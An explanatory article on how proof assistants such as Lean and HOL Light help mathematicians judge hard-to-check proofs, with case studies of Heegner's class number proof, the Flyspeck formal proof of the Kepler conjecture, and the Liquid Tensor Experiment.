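# Using proof assistants to decide whether to trust novel or opaque proofs

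## Why are correct proofs sometimes turned away, and what can a proof assistant change?

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical proofs in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. Well-known examples are Lean, HOL Light, Isabelle and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). One way mathematicians now use these programs is to decide whether to believe a proof that experts cannot easily check by reading.

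Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it. An author submits a written proof (one in ordinary mathematical language) to a journal, and the editor sends it to referees, a few specialists who try to follow it and report back. Everyone else mostly takes their word. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust.

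The method can fail through *false acceptance*, treating an incorrect proof as correct, or *false rejection*, treating a correct proof as wrong. A third outcome is *no verdict*, when checking ends, or never starts, without showing whether the proof is correct. A referee who gives up halfway has produced no verdict, whatever the editor then does with the paper.

Novel proofs and opaque proofs are at particular risk of false rejection. A novel proof uses methods that its readers have not met before, though it may be short and clear to anyone who learns them. The available experts cannot fully follow an opaque proof because of its length, its computations or a lack of explanation. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, was opaque because of its length and computations. Kurt Heegner's proof, published in 1952, was short but both novel and opaque.

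### Heegner and the tenth field

Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way. Number theorists also work in larger systems, made by adding the square root of a negative number to the integers, where unique factorization often fails. For example, with √−5 added, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of those four factors can be factored further. A system's class number measures how badly unique factorization fails, and a class number of one means that it holds. Carl Friedrich Gauss published a conjecture in 1801 that, in its modern form, says only nine of these systems (strictly speaking, imaginary quadratic fields) have class number one: those built from the square roots of −1, −2, −3, −7, −11, −19, −43, −67 and −163. By 1934, Heilbronn and Linfoot had proved that there could be at most one more (Goldfeld, 1985, *Gauss' Class Number Problem for Imaginary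 Quadratic Fields*).

Heegner, a private scholar in Berlin with a background in electronics, ruled out the tenth in *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952). He showed that each system with class number one gives a whole-number solution of y² = 2x(x³ + 1), then found all these solutions and confirmed that the known list was complete. The first step depended on complex multiplication, a theory that Heinrich Weber had set out in a textbook decades earlier and that had since gone out of fashion. According to Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, nobody was left in 1952 who knew Weber's book well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done.

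Heegner's paper had a cool reception. Bruno Schoeneberg, reviewing it in 1954, summarized the result and added that he found several of the proofs *unverständlich* (incomprehensible). *Imaginary quadratic fields with class number 1* (Bínovský, 2021) collects other reactions. Jean-Pierre Serre, a leading number theorist, admitted that he had once tried to follow the argument and "got nowhere". Sarvadaman Chowla wrote in a Princeton seminar volume that the claim "seems unjustified" but gave no reason. In 1963 Harold Stark, then a doctoral student working on the same problem, came across the paper. His adviser went to a conference in Boulder to ask about it, and experts whose names Stark never learned said that Heegner was wrong.

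The doubters' one definite objection was that Heegner relied on an unproved conjecture of Weber's. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, calls this "absolutely false" for the class number proof. The confusion is understandable because Weber had made two claims about the values of a certain function at certain points. The weaker claim, for which he offered a proof, was that the square of the value lies in a particular number field. The stronger claim, which he only conjectured, was that the value itself does. Heegner used the stronger claim for other results in the paper, but his class number argument needs only the weaker one.

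Heegner's proof did have a gap, though. He had simply cited Weber's proof of the weaker claim, which was incomplete, as Bínovský explains. Stark filled the gap in 1969 and found that Weber's own methods were enough to do so.

Heegner died in early 1965, before a second proof changed people's minds about his. In 1966 Alan Baker and Stark each solved the problem independently, and Stark's argument arrived at the same equations as Heegner's by a different route. The answer was now beyond dispute, and mathematicians became interested in Heegner's paper. Birch, who had heard in 1966 that it was wrong, had to read Weber first, without good German. By the end of 1967 he was satisfied that Heegner was right. Max Deuring published a repair in 1968.

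Heegner's case is a slightly messy example of false rejection. Goldfeld writes that the paper contained some mistakes. Samuel Patterson, who wrote a second review of *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* in 2011, thinks that some of the early scepticism was fair, because the older literature on complex multiplication contained errors and Heegner was the first to use the theory's full strength to solve an open problem. Still, mathematicians dismissed the whole proof as wrong for more than a decade, even though the theorem was true, the strategy was sound and the repair was small.

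### What a referee's doubt is worth

In his remark, Schoeneberg honestly gave no verdict on the proof. But by 1963 the experts at Boulder were treating the paper as refuted, although nobody had pointed to a step of the class number proof that failed. Being unable to follow a proof is usually not enough reason to conclude that it is wrong, though the inference is tempting.

A referee's doubt is evidence of error only to the extent that it arises more often with wrong proofs than with correct ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for papers as terse as Heegner's, referees give up on 60 of every 100 correct proofs and 70 of every 100 wrong ones. A referee who starts at even odds and then gives up should raise the chance of error from 50% to only about 54%. Now suppose that referees name a specific broken step in 25 of every 100 wrong proofs, and mistakenly do so in 1 of every 100 correct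 ones. A referee who starts at even odds and names such a step should raise the chance of error to about 96%. The referee who gives up has learned something about the exposition, and perhaps about the limits of his or her own training, but very little about whether the proof is correct.

Repeating a judgement does not make it much more reliable either. If Chowla's remark, the advice from Boulder and what Birch heard in 1966 all go back to a few people who had stopped reading the proof, they should count as one judgement rather than three.

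The referees still had a case, because famous problems attract many failed solutions, readers have little time, and forming an informed opinion of this paper required long study of an old German textbook. It is reasonable to decline that work, but a low opinion formed without it is based on the track record of such claims, not on anything in the paper. Patterson suspects that the leading German mathematicians of the day might have made more effort for an established figure than for an eccentric outsider.

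### What a proof assistant does

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes too many steps to be practical by hand. What follows describes Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 and which Hales calls the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Other proof assistants differ in detail.

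Formalization is the translation of mathematics into the proof assistant's language. A person or a program first writes the formal statement, which consists of the theorem and every definition it uses, in Lean. For Heegner's theorem, this would mean defining imaginary quadratic fields and their class numbers, then stating that exactly nine of these fields have class number one.

The author then writes the proof, sometimes in full but more often using tactics, which are short commands such as "simplify this expression" or "split into cases". Each tactic runs a small program that looks for the necessary steps. When the author is an AI system, the work is called autoformalization. Hales reports that this became practical in 2026 and cites the example of Anthropic's translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

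Lean then expands what the author wrote into one long expression in a much simpler language, with nothing left implicit. It passes this expression to the kernel, the small part of the system that checks each step and that must be correct for the result to be trusted. The kernel works out which statement the expression proves, then accepts the proof if this matches the formal statement and rejects it otherwise.

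Nobody therefore has to trust the tactics or the AI system. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that however complicated the search for a proof, the result must pass the same small checker. If a tactic is faulty or an AI system presents an invalid proof as valid, the kernel rejects the resulting expression. Kernels can have bugs too, but Lean's is small enough for outsiders to write an independent program that checks the same proof again.

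Likewise, a refusal shows only that this expression does not prove this statement. The theorem may still be true, and the written proof may be fine apart from a detail the author skipped. A refusal therefore leaves the theorem with no verdict, though the proof assistant usually indicates where the problem is.

No proof starts from nothing. Underneath everything lie the axioms, statements that the system accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three:

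- two statements that imply each other count as equal;
- if a collection is not empty, one may choose a member of it;
- when one sorts objects into classes, related objects become equal.

Users can add their own axioms, which is risky. Lean's tutorial chapter *Propositions and Proofs* declares a falsehood as an axiom and derives 1 = 0 from it in a single line. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, explains that, as a safeguard, the system tracks which axioms each proof depends on and lets anyone list them.

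Lean's users together maintain Mathlib, a library built on the axioms. By Hales's count, it holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. An author who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard tool of analysis, can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again. If Mathlib has nothing on a subject, the author must first formalize the background material.

Lean also lets authors leave gaps in a proof. Writing `sorry` in place of a proof makes Lean accept the claim for now, so people can outline a long proof first and fill in the details later. A finished proof must not contain `sorry`, because it uses a special axiom that can prove anything. Lean's guide to validating proofs warns that the editor's check marks appear beside a theorem even when an earlier result it relies on still contains a `sorry`. The special axiom does appear in the list of axioms the theorem depends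 on.

Such a list would have been useful in 1963. If someone had formalized Heegner's paper and entered Weber's two claims as named axioms, the list for the class number theorem would have included the weaker claim but not the stronger one. That would have answered the doubters' objection and shown where the real gap was. But whoever formalized the paper would have needed to understand both Heegner and Weber, and the original problem was that too few people did.

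### A five-line example

Here is a complete Lean proof that "B and A" follows from "A and B". The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow → means "implies".

```lean
theorem and_flip (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h : A ∧ B =>
    have a : A := And.left h
    have b : B := And.right h
    show B ∧ A from And.intro b a
```

The first line is the formal statement that `A ∧ B` implies `B ∧ A` for arbitrary propositions `A` and `B`. `Prop` is Lean's type of propositions, and the name `and_flip` is only a label. The proof comes after the `:=`.

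The second line assumes a proof of the hypothesis, `A ∧ B`, and names it `h`. Lean treats a proof of an implication as a function that takes a proof of the first statement and returns a proof of the second. The keyword `fun` begins such a function.

The third line takes the left half of `h`, which is a proof of `A`, and names it `a`. The fourth takes the right half, a proof of `B`, and names it `b`. In the last line, `And.intro` joins two proofs into a proof of an "and" statement. Since `b` comes first, the result is a proof of `B ∧ A`.

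Without the convenient names, the whole proof is `fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)`. The kernel checks it from the inside out.

| Piece of the proof | What it proves |
|---|---|
| `h` | `A ∧ B`, by assumption |
| `And.right h` | `B` |
| `And.left h` | `A` |
| `And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)` | `B ∧ A` |
| the whole function | `A ∧ B → B ∧ A` |

The kernel compares the last row with the statement in the first line of the code. They match, so it accepts the theorem. Had the author written `And.intro a b` by mistake, the function would have proved `A ∧ B → A ∧ B`, and the comparison would have failed. (Lean's outer layers would catch so simple a slip before the kernel saw it, but the kernel would refuse it on the same ground.)

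Now suppose the author makes the same slip in the first line too, and states the theorem as `A ∧ B → A ∧ B`. The proof matches the statement again, so the kernel accepts it, but the theorem is now trivial and its name describes a different result. Lean's guide accordingly distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the proof's validity.

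The kernel would check Heegner's modular functions the same way it checks this swap, and neither the reliance on Weber nor the author's obscurity would affect the result. But someone still has to write the first line, and someone has to read it, along with all the definitions behind it, and agree that it matches what Gauss meant. Is that enough to trust a proof when nobody has followed the rest of it?

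## How did the Flyspeck project settle a proof that its referees could not certify?

The Kepler conjecture, which Johannes Kepler stated in 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Mathematicians call this arrangement the face-centred cubic packing. Its density, the share of space that the balls fill, is π/√18, or about 0.74.

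The packing's density, π/√18, is easy to check. The packing repeats in cubes, with a ball of radius 1 centred at each corner and in the middle of each face. One eighth of each corner ball and half of each face ball lie inside the cube, so the cube contains 8 × 1/8 + 6 × 1/2 = 4 balls' worth of volume, or 16π/3. Balls touch along the diagonal of a face, so the diagonal has length 4, the side has length 2√2 and the cube has volume 16√2. Dividing 16π/3 by 16√2 gives π/√18.

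The hard part is proving that no other arrangement is denser. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Twelve referees spent years on it but could not certify it, so Hales turned to proof assistants.

### How the 1998 proof works

A packing contains infinitely many balls, so describing one takes infinitely many numbers. A natural way around this is to prove a bound for each ball and its neighbours, then add up the results. In an introduction to Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011), the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias explains why the simplest version of this approach fails. That version assigns each ball the region of space closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. Twelve neighbours can surround a ball so that this region is a regular dodecahedron, and the ball then fills about 75.5% of it, more than the conjecture allows on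 average. Regular dodecahedra do not fit together to fill space, so this does not disprove the conjecture, but a proof has to offset such dense regions against less dense ones nearby.

Hales and Ferguson divided space by a more complicated rule, which took them 49 pages to set out. The rule reduced the conjecture to a claim about one ball and the balls close to it. They then supposed that some cluster of balls violated the claim, and began ruling out every such cluster.

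A cluster can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each neighbouring ball and a line between balls that are close together. Hales showed that the graph of any cluster that broke the claim would have to meet a long list of conditions, and he called the graphs that meet them tame. A computer program produced a list of 5,128 tame graphs, which reduced the problem to a finite number of cases.

The proof then had to show that each graph on the list was impossible as an arrangement of real balls. The distances and angles in a cluster obey nonlinear constraints, which are hard to work with, so the proof replaces them with looser linear ones. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017), the official account of the later project, gives a small example. Suppose that x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Replace x² with y, and keep only the fact that y ≥ 4. Then x + y ≤ 3, but x ≥ 2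 and y ≥ 4 give x + y ≥ 6, so no such x exists. A problem of this kind is called a linear program, and the 1998 proof used about 100,000 of them, with many more variables.

The linear constraints depend in turn on about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, mostly in six variables or fewer. Six variables arise naturally because a tetrahedron with its corners at four ball centres has six edges. Hales and Ferguson proved these inequalities with interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. To prove that x is greater than arctan x for x between 1 and 2, for example, a computer could first calculate that arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so x − arctan x lies between −0.11 and 1.22. That range includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove the inequality. A sharper method that also uses the function's derivatives gives a range of 0.108 to 0.927, which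 is entirely positive and therefore does. If the sharper method also fails, the program cuts the range of x into pieces and tries each one separately.

### What the referees could not check

*Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most prestigious journal in the field, asked Hales to submit the proof. Thomas (2004), in *Welcome to the maths lab*, describes the review, drawing on a talk by Robert MacPherson, one of the journal's editors. Hales submitted 250 pages of argument and more than 3 gigabytes of code and data, and twelve experts began work in 1999. Four years later the chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct but that the panel could not completely certify it. "We failed," MacPherson said. Everything the referees checked was as Hales had described it, but there was too much to check.

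The main obstacle to certifying the proof was its code, which Hales, Harrison and colleagues describe in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2010). Hales had written more than 50,000 lines in several programming languages, and Ferguson had written 137,000 lines of C, many of them copied from one place to another. (A well-known computer proof of the four colour theorem, about colouring maps, took fewer than 3,000.) The two had run thousands of separate calculations over four years, and some that the proof cites were hard to find afterwards. They had optimized the programs heavily to run on 1990s computers, often without explaining how. The code also switched the processor's rounding mode in at least 400 places, and each switch affected every calculation that followed. The referees gave only "a passing glance" to the 2,000 or so lines of Java that listed the tame graphs, although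 a graph missing from that list could have been a counterexample to the conjecture.

Understanding one part of the proof also didn't help much with the next. A referee who follows the main idea of an ordinary proof can often see why the details must work out. Hales's proof had hundreds of inequalities with little structure in common, and each was true only because a calculation came out that way. MacPherson borrowed a comparison from the writer Ian Stewart, who had likened Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to *War and Peace* and Hales's proof to a telephone directory.

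In American Scientist's *The Proof Is in the Packing*, an early report on the proof, Robert Connelly of Cornell University suggested that checking it might be more like repeating an experiment than reading line by line. The *Annals* eventually took a similar view. It published a shortened version of the written argument in 2005, and the full proof appeared in *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in 2006. The *Annals* editors also adopted a policy that referees need not check the computer part of a proof line by line, provided the authors have taken suitable precautions against error.

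Fejes Tóth's panel reached no verdict on the proof. Nobody on the panel called it wrong, and the journal did not reject it. Unlike Heegner's critics, the panel reported what it had found and how far it had got.

The panel was also right not to treat 99% as certainty. Spot checks are good at detecting widespread carelessness but often miss a single mistake. If one step in a thousand is wrong and the referees check a hundred steps at random, they will miss the wrong one nine times out of ten. In a proof that must eliminate every possible counterexample, even one wrong step may leave a counterexample undetected.

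### Rewriting the proof before checking it

In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. The name contains the letters F, P and K in order, for "Formal Proof of Kepler". In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, a critical look back at the project, Hales (2024) says that it grew out of frustration and was an attempt to "bypass the referees", though he also believed that formal proof would become central to mathematics.

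The 1998 text turned out to be a poor basis for formalization. As Hales added the details that a proof assistant would need, the manuscript grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Much of the length came from the complicated rule for dividing up space. In 2007 Christian Marchal proposed a different rule that needed more computing but much less explanation, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it.

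Hales also replaced arguments about drawings in the plane with arguments about hypermaps, which describe a graph purely by lists of what is next to what. Georges Gonthier had used hypermaps in formalizing the four colour theorem. In 1998 Hales and Ferguson had done as much as they could by hand and left the rest to the computer. In the new version, Hales gave the computer any tedious step it could handle. He writes that by the end, the collection of nonlinear inequalities was completely different from the original one.

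*Dense Sphere Packings* (2012) served as the Flyspeck project's blueprint, a detailed human-readable plan that the team formalized step by step. The team wrote the blueprint and the formal proof together, and often revised the blueprint when they had difficulty formalizing it. Each lemma had a random seven-letter code, such as OUIJTWY, so that people could match the two versions as both changed.

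### The four parts of the formal proof

The team formalized the written argument in HOL Light, whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long. John Harrison, who created HOL Light, supplied most of the background geometry and analysis. Groups in Pittsburgh and Hanoi and individual contributors worked on separate lemmas. Since the kernel would check every proof, the contributors did not need to vouch for one another's work.

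The list of graphs was the first part to be finished, and the only one done in Isabelle. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote the Java program as definitions in Isabelle's logic. They proved that the rewritten program's output includes every tame graph, and that every graph in the output matches one on the stored list. The program sometimes produces graphs that are not tame, but these only add cases to rule out later, whereas a missing tame graph could hide a counterexample.

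Their work showed that the 1998 list was complete but longer than necessary. Of its 5,128 graphs, at most 2,771 were both tame and different from one another. When the blueprint changed the definition of "tame", the list grew to 18,762, and the program had to go through about two billion graphs to produce it. So that the run finishes in hours, Isabelle translates the definitions into an ordinary program, runs it and accepts the answer as a theorem. The reader therefore has to trust the translation and the software that runs the program, as well as the kernel.

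The team did not need to trust the software that solved the linear programs. In the small example above, the contradiction comes from adding two inequalities and comparing the total with a third. For a real linear program, one must first multiply each inequality by a suitable number. Ordinary software did the hard work of finding those numbers, and HOL Light checked them using only multiplication and addition. A wrong set of numbers would have failed to give a contradiction. Steven Obua's doctoral work had ruled out about 92.5% of the 2,771 graphs on the list in this way, and Alexey Solovyev later built the version that completed the job for the blueprint proof.

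Solovyev also did most of the work on the nonlinear inequalities, which the team had expected from the start to be the hardest part. In a proof, HOL Light derives every sum as a small theorem from the rules of logic, which is orders of magnitude slower than using the processor's built-in arithmetic. Solovyev sped this up by storing large addition and multiplication tables as theorems and by working out in advance the lowest precision that would suffice for each calculation. Ordinary programs first searched for a way to divide each range into pieces, and HOL Light then checked only the pieces in the final division.

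| Part | Proof assistant | Number of cases | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written argument | HOL Light | not applicable | about 5 hours |
| List of tame graphs | Isabelle | 18,762 graphs on the list | a few hours |
| Linear programs | HOL Light | 43,078 | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | more than 23,000, after splitting | about 5,000 processor-hours |

The computation in the last row took less than a week in the summer of 2014, because the team ran it on 32 rented cloud processor cores at once. A second run at Radboud University that October gave identical results.

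The Flyspeck project announced its completion on 10 August 2014. Hales estimates that it took about 20 work-years and about half a million lines of proof scripts. It also needed an author who understood the proof and would spend more than a decade rewriting it. The official account, which has 22 authors, then went through its own peer review. The journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* received it in November 2014, accepted it in December 2016 and published it in 2017.

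### How the parts fit together

The central HOL Light theorem is that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. Separate runs established these two conditions, and the team had to connect those runs to the theorem to finish the proof.

The inequalities were proved in many parallel HOL Light sessions. HOL Light normally cannot transfer a theorem between sessions without proving it again. The team therefore made a modified version that accepts a theorem from another session if its digital fingerprint matches. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the theorem and every definition and axiom behind it, down to the kernel. This prevents a session from using an inequality that another session proved under a different definition of the same function. The team used the modified version only to combine the inequalities into a single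 theorem.

The graph classification theorem was harder to transfer because it was proved in Isabelle, and no suitable tool could carry the proof into HOL Light. The team copied the statement and all its definitions by hand, and the copied statement is an assumption in HOL Light. The two systems use slightly different logics, but this is not a serious worry because a tame graph has at most 15 vertices. In principle, one could therefore expand the theorem into a huge but finite list of yes-or-no conditions, which would mean the same thing in either system.

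A copying mistake would be more serious. If the copyist had left out one of the conditions for being tame, more graphs would have counted as tame in HOL Light, and the assumption that the list contains all of them might have been false. In that case, HOL Light would have derived the Kepler conjecture from a false assumption. Neither kernel would have reported an error, because each would have checked its own half correctly. Adding a condition by accident would be less serious. The assumption would then cover fewer graphs, and the proof would fail in HOL Light if it needed any of the excluded ones.

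Hales and colleagues call this hand translation the project's "single greatest vulnerability to error", but note that it involved only rote copying and no mathematical reasoning. Both systems read the list of 18,762 graphs from the same master file, so nobody had to retype it. The risk seems small, but even after 20 work-years of formalization, part of the proof depends on people comparing two short texts by eye.

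### What the work found wrong

The 2010 revision by Hales and colleagues includes several pages of corrections to the published proof. Most are trivial, such as a misspelt word or a wrong subscript. Others could have stopped a careful reader, including a misplaced decimal point (0.2274 for 0.02274), a definition omitted from the published version, and a section printed in the wrong place. The bound in one lemma did not follow from the theorem cited for it, and repairing the lemma took new computer calculations.

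The most serious problem was a gap in the proof of a result called the main estimate. The proof required certain regions, drawn on a sphere around the central ball, to be simple polygons, with outlines that do not touch or cross themselves. Where one was not, the proof called for sliding a group of neighbouring balls as a rigid unit until the outline became simple. It did not account for the possibility that the group might hit another ball and stop too soon. The revision proves in about 13 pages that this never happens, so the original claim was correct but its justification was incomplete.

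Hales and his colleagues found this gap while preparing the blueprint, not through a kernel check. The blueprint required them to write out steps that the original proof covered only briefly. At least in this case, much of the benefit of formalization came from the preparation.

The gap was also not where most people had been looking. It was in the written argument, which Thomas had described in 2004 as successfully checked. The program that listed the graphs, which the referees had barely looked at, had given a complete list. It did contain a bug, but the original calculation never triggered it. (The bug did cause an early draft of the blueprint to miss two graphs.)

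The project corrected hundreds of small errors. The proof published in 2006 was incomplete, although its strategy was sound and the theorem was true. The doubts about the 1998 proof were therefore partly justified, even though no referee had identified the gap.

Hales and colleagues say they cannot claim to have verified the original 1998 argument or its code, because they formalized the blueprint instead. The formal proof therefore settled whether the Kepler conjecture is true, but not whether the 1998 manuscript proved it, which is what the referees had been asked. Most mathematicians care more about whether the conjecture is true, and the 1998 proof deserves credit for supplying the strategy.

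### What an outsider has to check

Someone who wants to rely on Flyspeck does not need to read half a million lines, but does need to know what the final theorem means. In words, it says that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every radius r of at least 1, a spherical container of radius r centred at the origin contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

ball centres. A "packing" here is a set of points, the centres of balls of radius 1, with any two different points at least 2 apart.

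Dividing by r³ shows why this is the Kepler conjecture. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so the number of centres divided by r³ is roughly the share of the container that the balls fill. By the theorem, this share is at most π/√18 + c/r. The c/r term allows for balls that stick out through the container's wall, and it shrinks towards zero as the container grows. According to an informal calculation that Hales cites, c = 24,373 works for every packing. With that value, c/r is about 0.024 when r is a million and 0.000024 when r is a billion.

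The team chose this wording to keep the statement short. It avoids volumes and limits, which would have required an outsider to read long definitions. It also leaves out the cannonball pyramid, so the reader needs the calculation at the start of this section to see that the pyramid reaches the bound. It leaves out any claim that the pyramid is the only best packing, which would be false because shifting its layers sideways gives infinitely many others of the same density. An appendix to the official account proves basic facts about the symbols in the statement, such as the square root and π, as evidence that they mean what a reader would expect.

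Mark Adams, a member of the team, drew up the steps of an audit. The auditor should

- rerun the proof scripts and confirm that they produce the stated theorem;
- read the definitions behind it;
- make sure that nobody has added an axiom;
- examine the proof assistant itself, including the way it displays formulas on the screen.

Adams advises auditors to assume malicious intent, because a dishonest user could exploit a flaw that nobody would hit by accident. Auditors of Flyspeck must also compare the Isabelle and HOL Light versions of the graph theorem and inspect the modified HOL Light that gathered the inequalities. Most of this work requires someone who knows the two proof assistants, and only a small part requires an expert on sphere packing. In 1999, by contrast, the journal had to find twelve people who could follow the geometry.

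Flyspeck's public code repository includes an installation guide for anyone who wants to recheck the proof. Hales reports that at least three groups have rechecked every part, including the long inequality calculations: the team itself, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee for the journal. Urban was also a co-author, so only the referee was clearly an outsider. Adams also exported the main part of the proof to HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant designed to be especially trustworthy, which accepted it. The exported proof took the three big calculations as assumptions, so this test did not check them.

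### How mathematicians received it, and what Hales would change

When the official account came out, *Proving the Kepler Conjecture*, a post from its publisher, Cambridge University Press, said that the account completely resolved whether the proof was valid and called it the definitive solution. That is fair if "the proof" means the blueprint version. The post also shows how much the result's standing had changed since 2003, when the referees were only 99% certain of the proof.

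Hales himself is less satisfied. He divides formalizers into scribes, who copy a proof faithfully, and revisionists like himself, who try to improve it. Each week he asked whether it would help more to formalize the existing proof or to revise the mathematics, and until shortly before the end the answer was always to revise. He gives two reasons. He is a mathematician by trade, and Flyspeck started from a fresh proof that had never had a normal review, whereas most large formalization projects start from a polished one that others have already reworked.

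Hales's main regret concerns the graphs. He still calls the hand translation from Isabelle the weakest link in the project. He also thinks it was a mistake to build on his old graph-drawing program, which he wrote in about 1993 with no thought of verification. The Isabelle proof defines a plane graph as anything that program can draw, while the rest of the project uses a standard mathematical definition. Hales had to prove that the two definitions were compatible, which meant verifying a HOL Light translation of an Isabelle translation of an ML translation of his own Java code. He found the work very unpleasant and concluded that one should never verify code that was not written with verification in mind.

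The weak link may eventually be removed. In unpublished work from 2018, Freek Wiedijk, Harrison and Solovyev took steps towards redoing the graph classification inside HOL Light, and Solovyev's experiments suggest that it would take about 3,000 hours of computing. The work was unfinished when Hales wrote his retrospective. He would also like a second version in which a computer generates the formal text from the human-readable one, because keeping the two consistent by hand took considerable effort.

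## How did the Liquid Tensor Experiment resolve an author's doubt about his own proof?

Heegner and Hales believed their proofs but could not get other people to certify them. Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, one of the most respected mathematicians in the world, had the opposite problem. His colleagues were ready to accept a theorem that he was not sure he had proved, so the danger was that they would accept a flawed proof.

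Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021) reports that Scholze worked out the proof in his head during one week in July 2019 and wrote almost nothing down. By Thursday afternoon a single piece was missing. He finished the proof on Friday despite a hangover, because he doubted that he could rebuild the argument in his head after a weekend away from it. He wrote it down in November. A year later he asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and prominent Lean advocate, whether Lean could check it.

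Buzzard passed the question on to other Lean users, including Johan Commelin, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Freiburg who knew both Lean and the mathematics. Commelin worried that he might spend two years on the check and then hear that everybody already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it. He therefore asked Scholze to explain publicly why the check was worth doing, which Scholze did on Buzzard's blog on 5 December 2020. They called the challenge the Liquid Tensor Experiment, after the "liquid" vector spaces in the theorem and Liquid Tension Experiment, a progressive rock band they both like.

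### Why a referee would not have been enough

In *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a talk about the project, Commelin (2023) went through Scholze's ten reasons for wanting a formal proof. Some concern how little anyone had checked the proof. Scholze had spent much of 2019 obsessed with it and thought nobody else had dared to look at its details. Study groups around the world were working through the surrounding theory, but all those he knew of had stopped before this proof.

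Scholze also distrusted his own persuasiveness, and he had reason to think that readers' approval was weaker evidence in his case than usual. In selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, he had twice received full marks for a wrong solution. Later he had a proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture, a problem in arithmetic geometry, that convinced some top mathematicians before it turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

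Scholze also meant the theorem to be a black box that others would cite without reading the proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed for years. He wrote that being 99.9% sure was not enough for a theorem of such importance.

The proof was also opaque, but for a different reason than Hales's, because a reader must keep so many objects in mind at once. Its hardest part fills only about 8 pages, by Buzzard's count in the discussion under Schmitt's *AI-discovered proof on psi-integrals* (2025), and involves no computer calculations. Scholze said that he could not hold all the objects in his "RAM" when he was looking for the proof, and he suspected that readers would have the same problem. In *Breaking the one-mind-barrier* (2022), Commelin reports that his attempts to understand the written version "all failed dramatically". The proof also draws on several fields that few people know together.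 In *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023), Commelin and Topaz list category theory, topos theory, homological algebra, analysis and topology, with combinatorics and convex geometry at a key step, and they think this mixture would have seriously challenged an ordinary refereeing process.

### What the theorem claims

Many mathematical objects have both an addition and a notion of closeness, and the standard way of combining the two has a defect. Take two copies of the real numbers, one with the usual notion of closeness and one with every number isolated from all the others. Send each number in the isolated copy to the same number in the usual copy. This map is continuous and matches each number with exactly one other, so by the ordinary rules of algebra the copies should be interchangeable, but the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … converges to 0 only in the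 usual copy.

Scholze and Dustin Clausen proposed replacing topological spaces, the standard framework for closeness, with condensed sets, which they explain in their lecture notes *Condensed Mathematics and Complex Geometry* (Clausen and Scholze, 2022). A condensed set records, for every profinite set S, the continuous maps from S into the object under study. Profinite sets are simple spaces that are limits of finite sets. For example, the infinite decimal expansions form a profinite set built from the 10 choices for the first digit, the 100 choices for the first two, and so on. The whole numbers together with a point at infinity form another, and a continuous map out of it is the same thing as a convergent sequence with its limit.

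This repairs the example. The usual copy of the real numbers has a record of every convergent sequence, while the isolated copy has a record only of those that eventually stop changing. Dividing the usual copy by the isolated one leaves an object that has a single point but is not zero, which accounts for the difference between the copies. Condensed abelian groups, which are condensed sets with an addition, obey the usual rules of algebra. Most familiar spaces also fit into the framework. The interval from 0 to 1, for instance, is the set of decimal expansions with pairs such as 0.0999… and 0.1000… glued together.

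Scholze wanted condensed sets to replace topological spaces throughout the foundations of mathematics. To do that, condensed sets had to work in functional analysis, the study of spaces, often infinite-dimensional, in which one can add vectors and take limits. A good space there is complete, which roughly means that it has no holes where limits should be. In the condensed setting, completeness is defined through weighted sums. Suppose a continuous map assigns a vector in the space to each point of a profinite set S. A measure distributes weight over S, and the vectors are to be added according to those weights. The space is complete in this sense if every such map extends from points to measures in exactly one way.

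Ordinary measures are the wrong choice. Clausen and Scholze take two standard spaces of sequences, one contained in the other. Both pass the test, but the quotient of the larger by the smaller fails it. To show the failure, they use the rule that turns each entry x into x log|x|. As a map into the quotient, this rule is zero on every basic sequence (a single 1 and otherwise zeros) but is not zero overall, so the zero map on basic sequences extends in two different ways.

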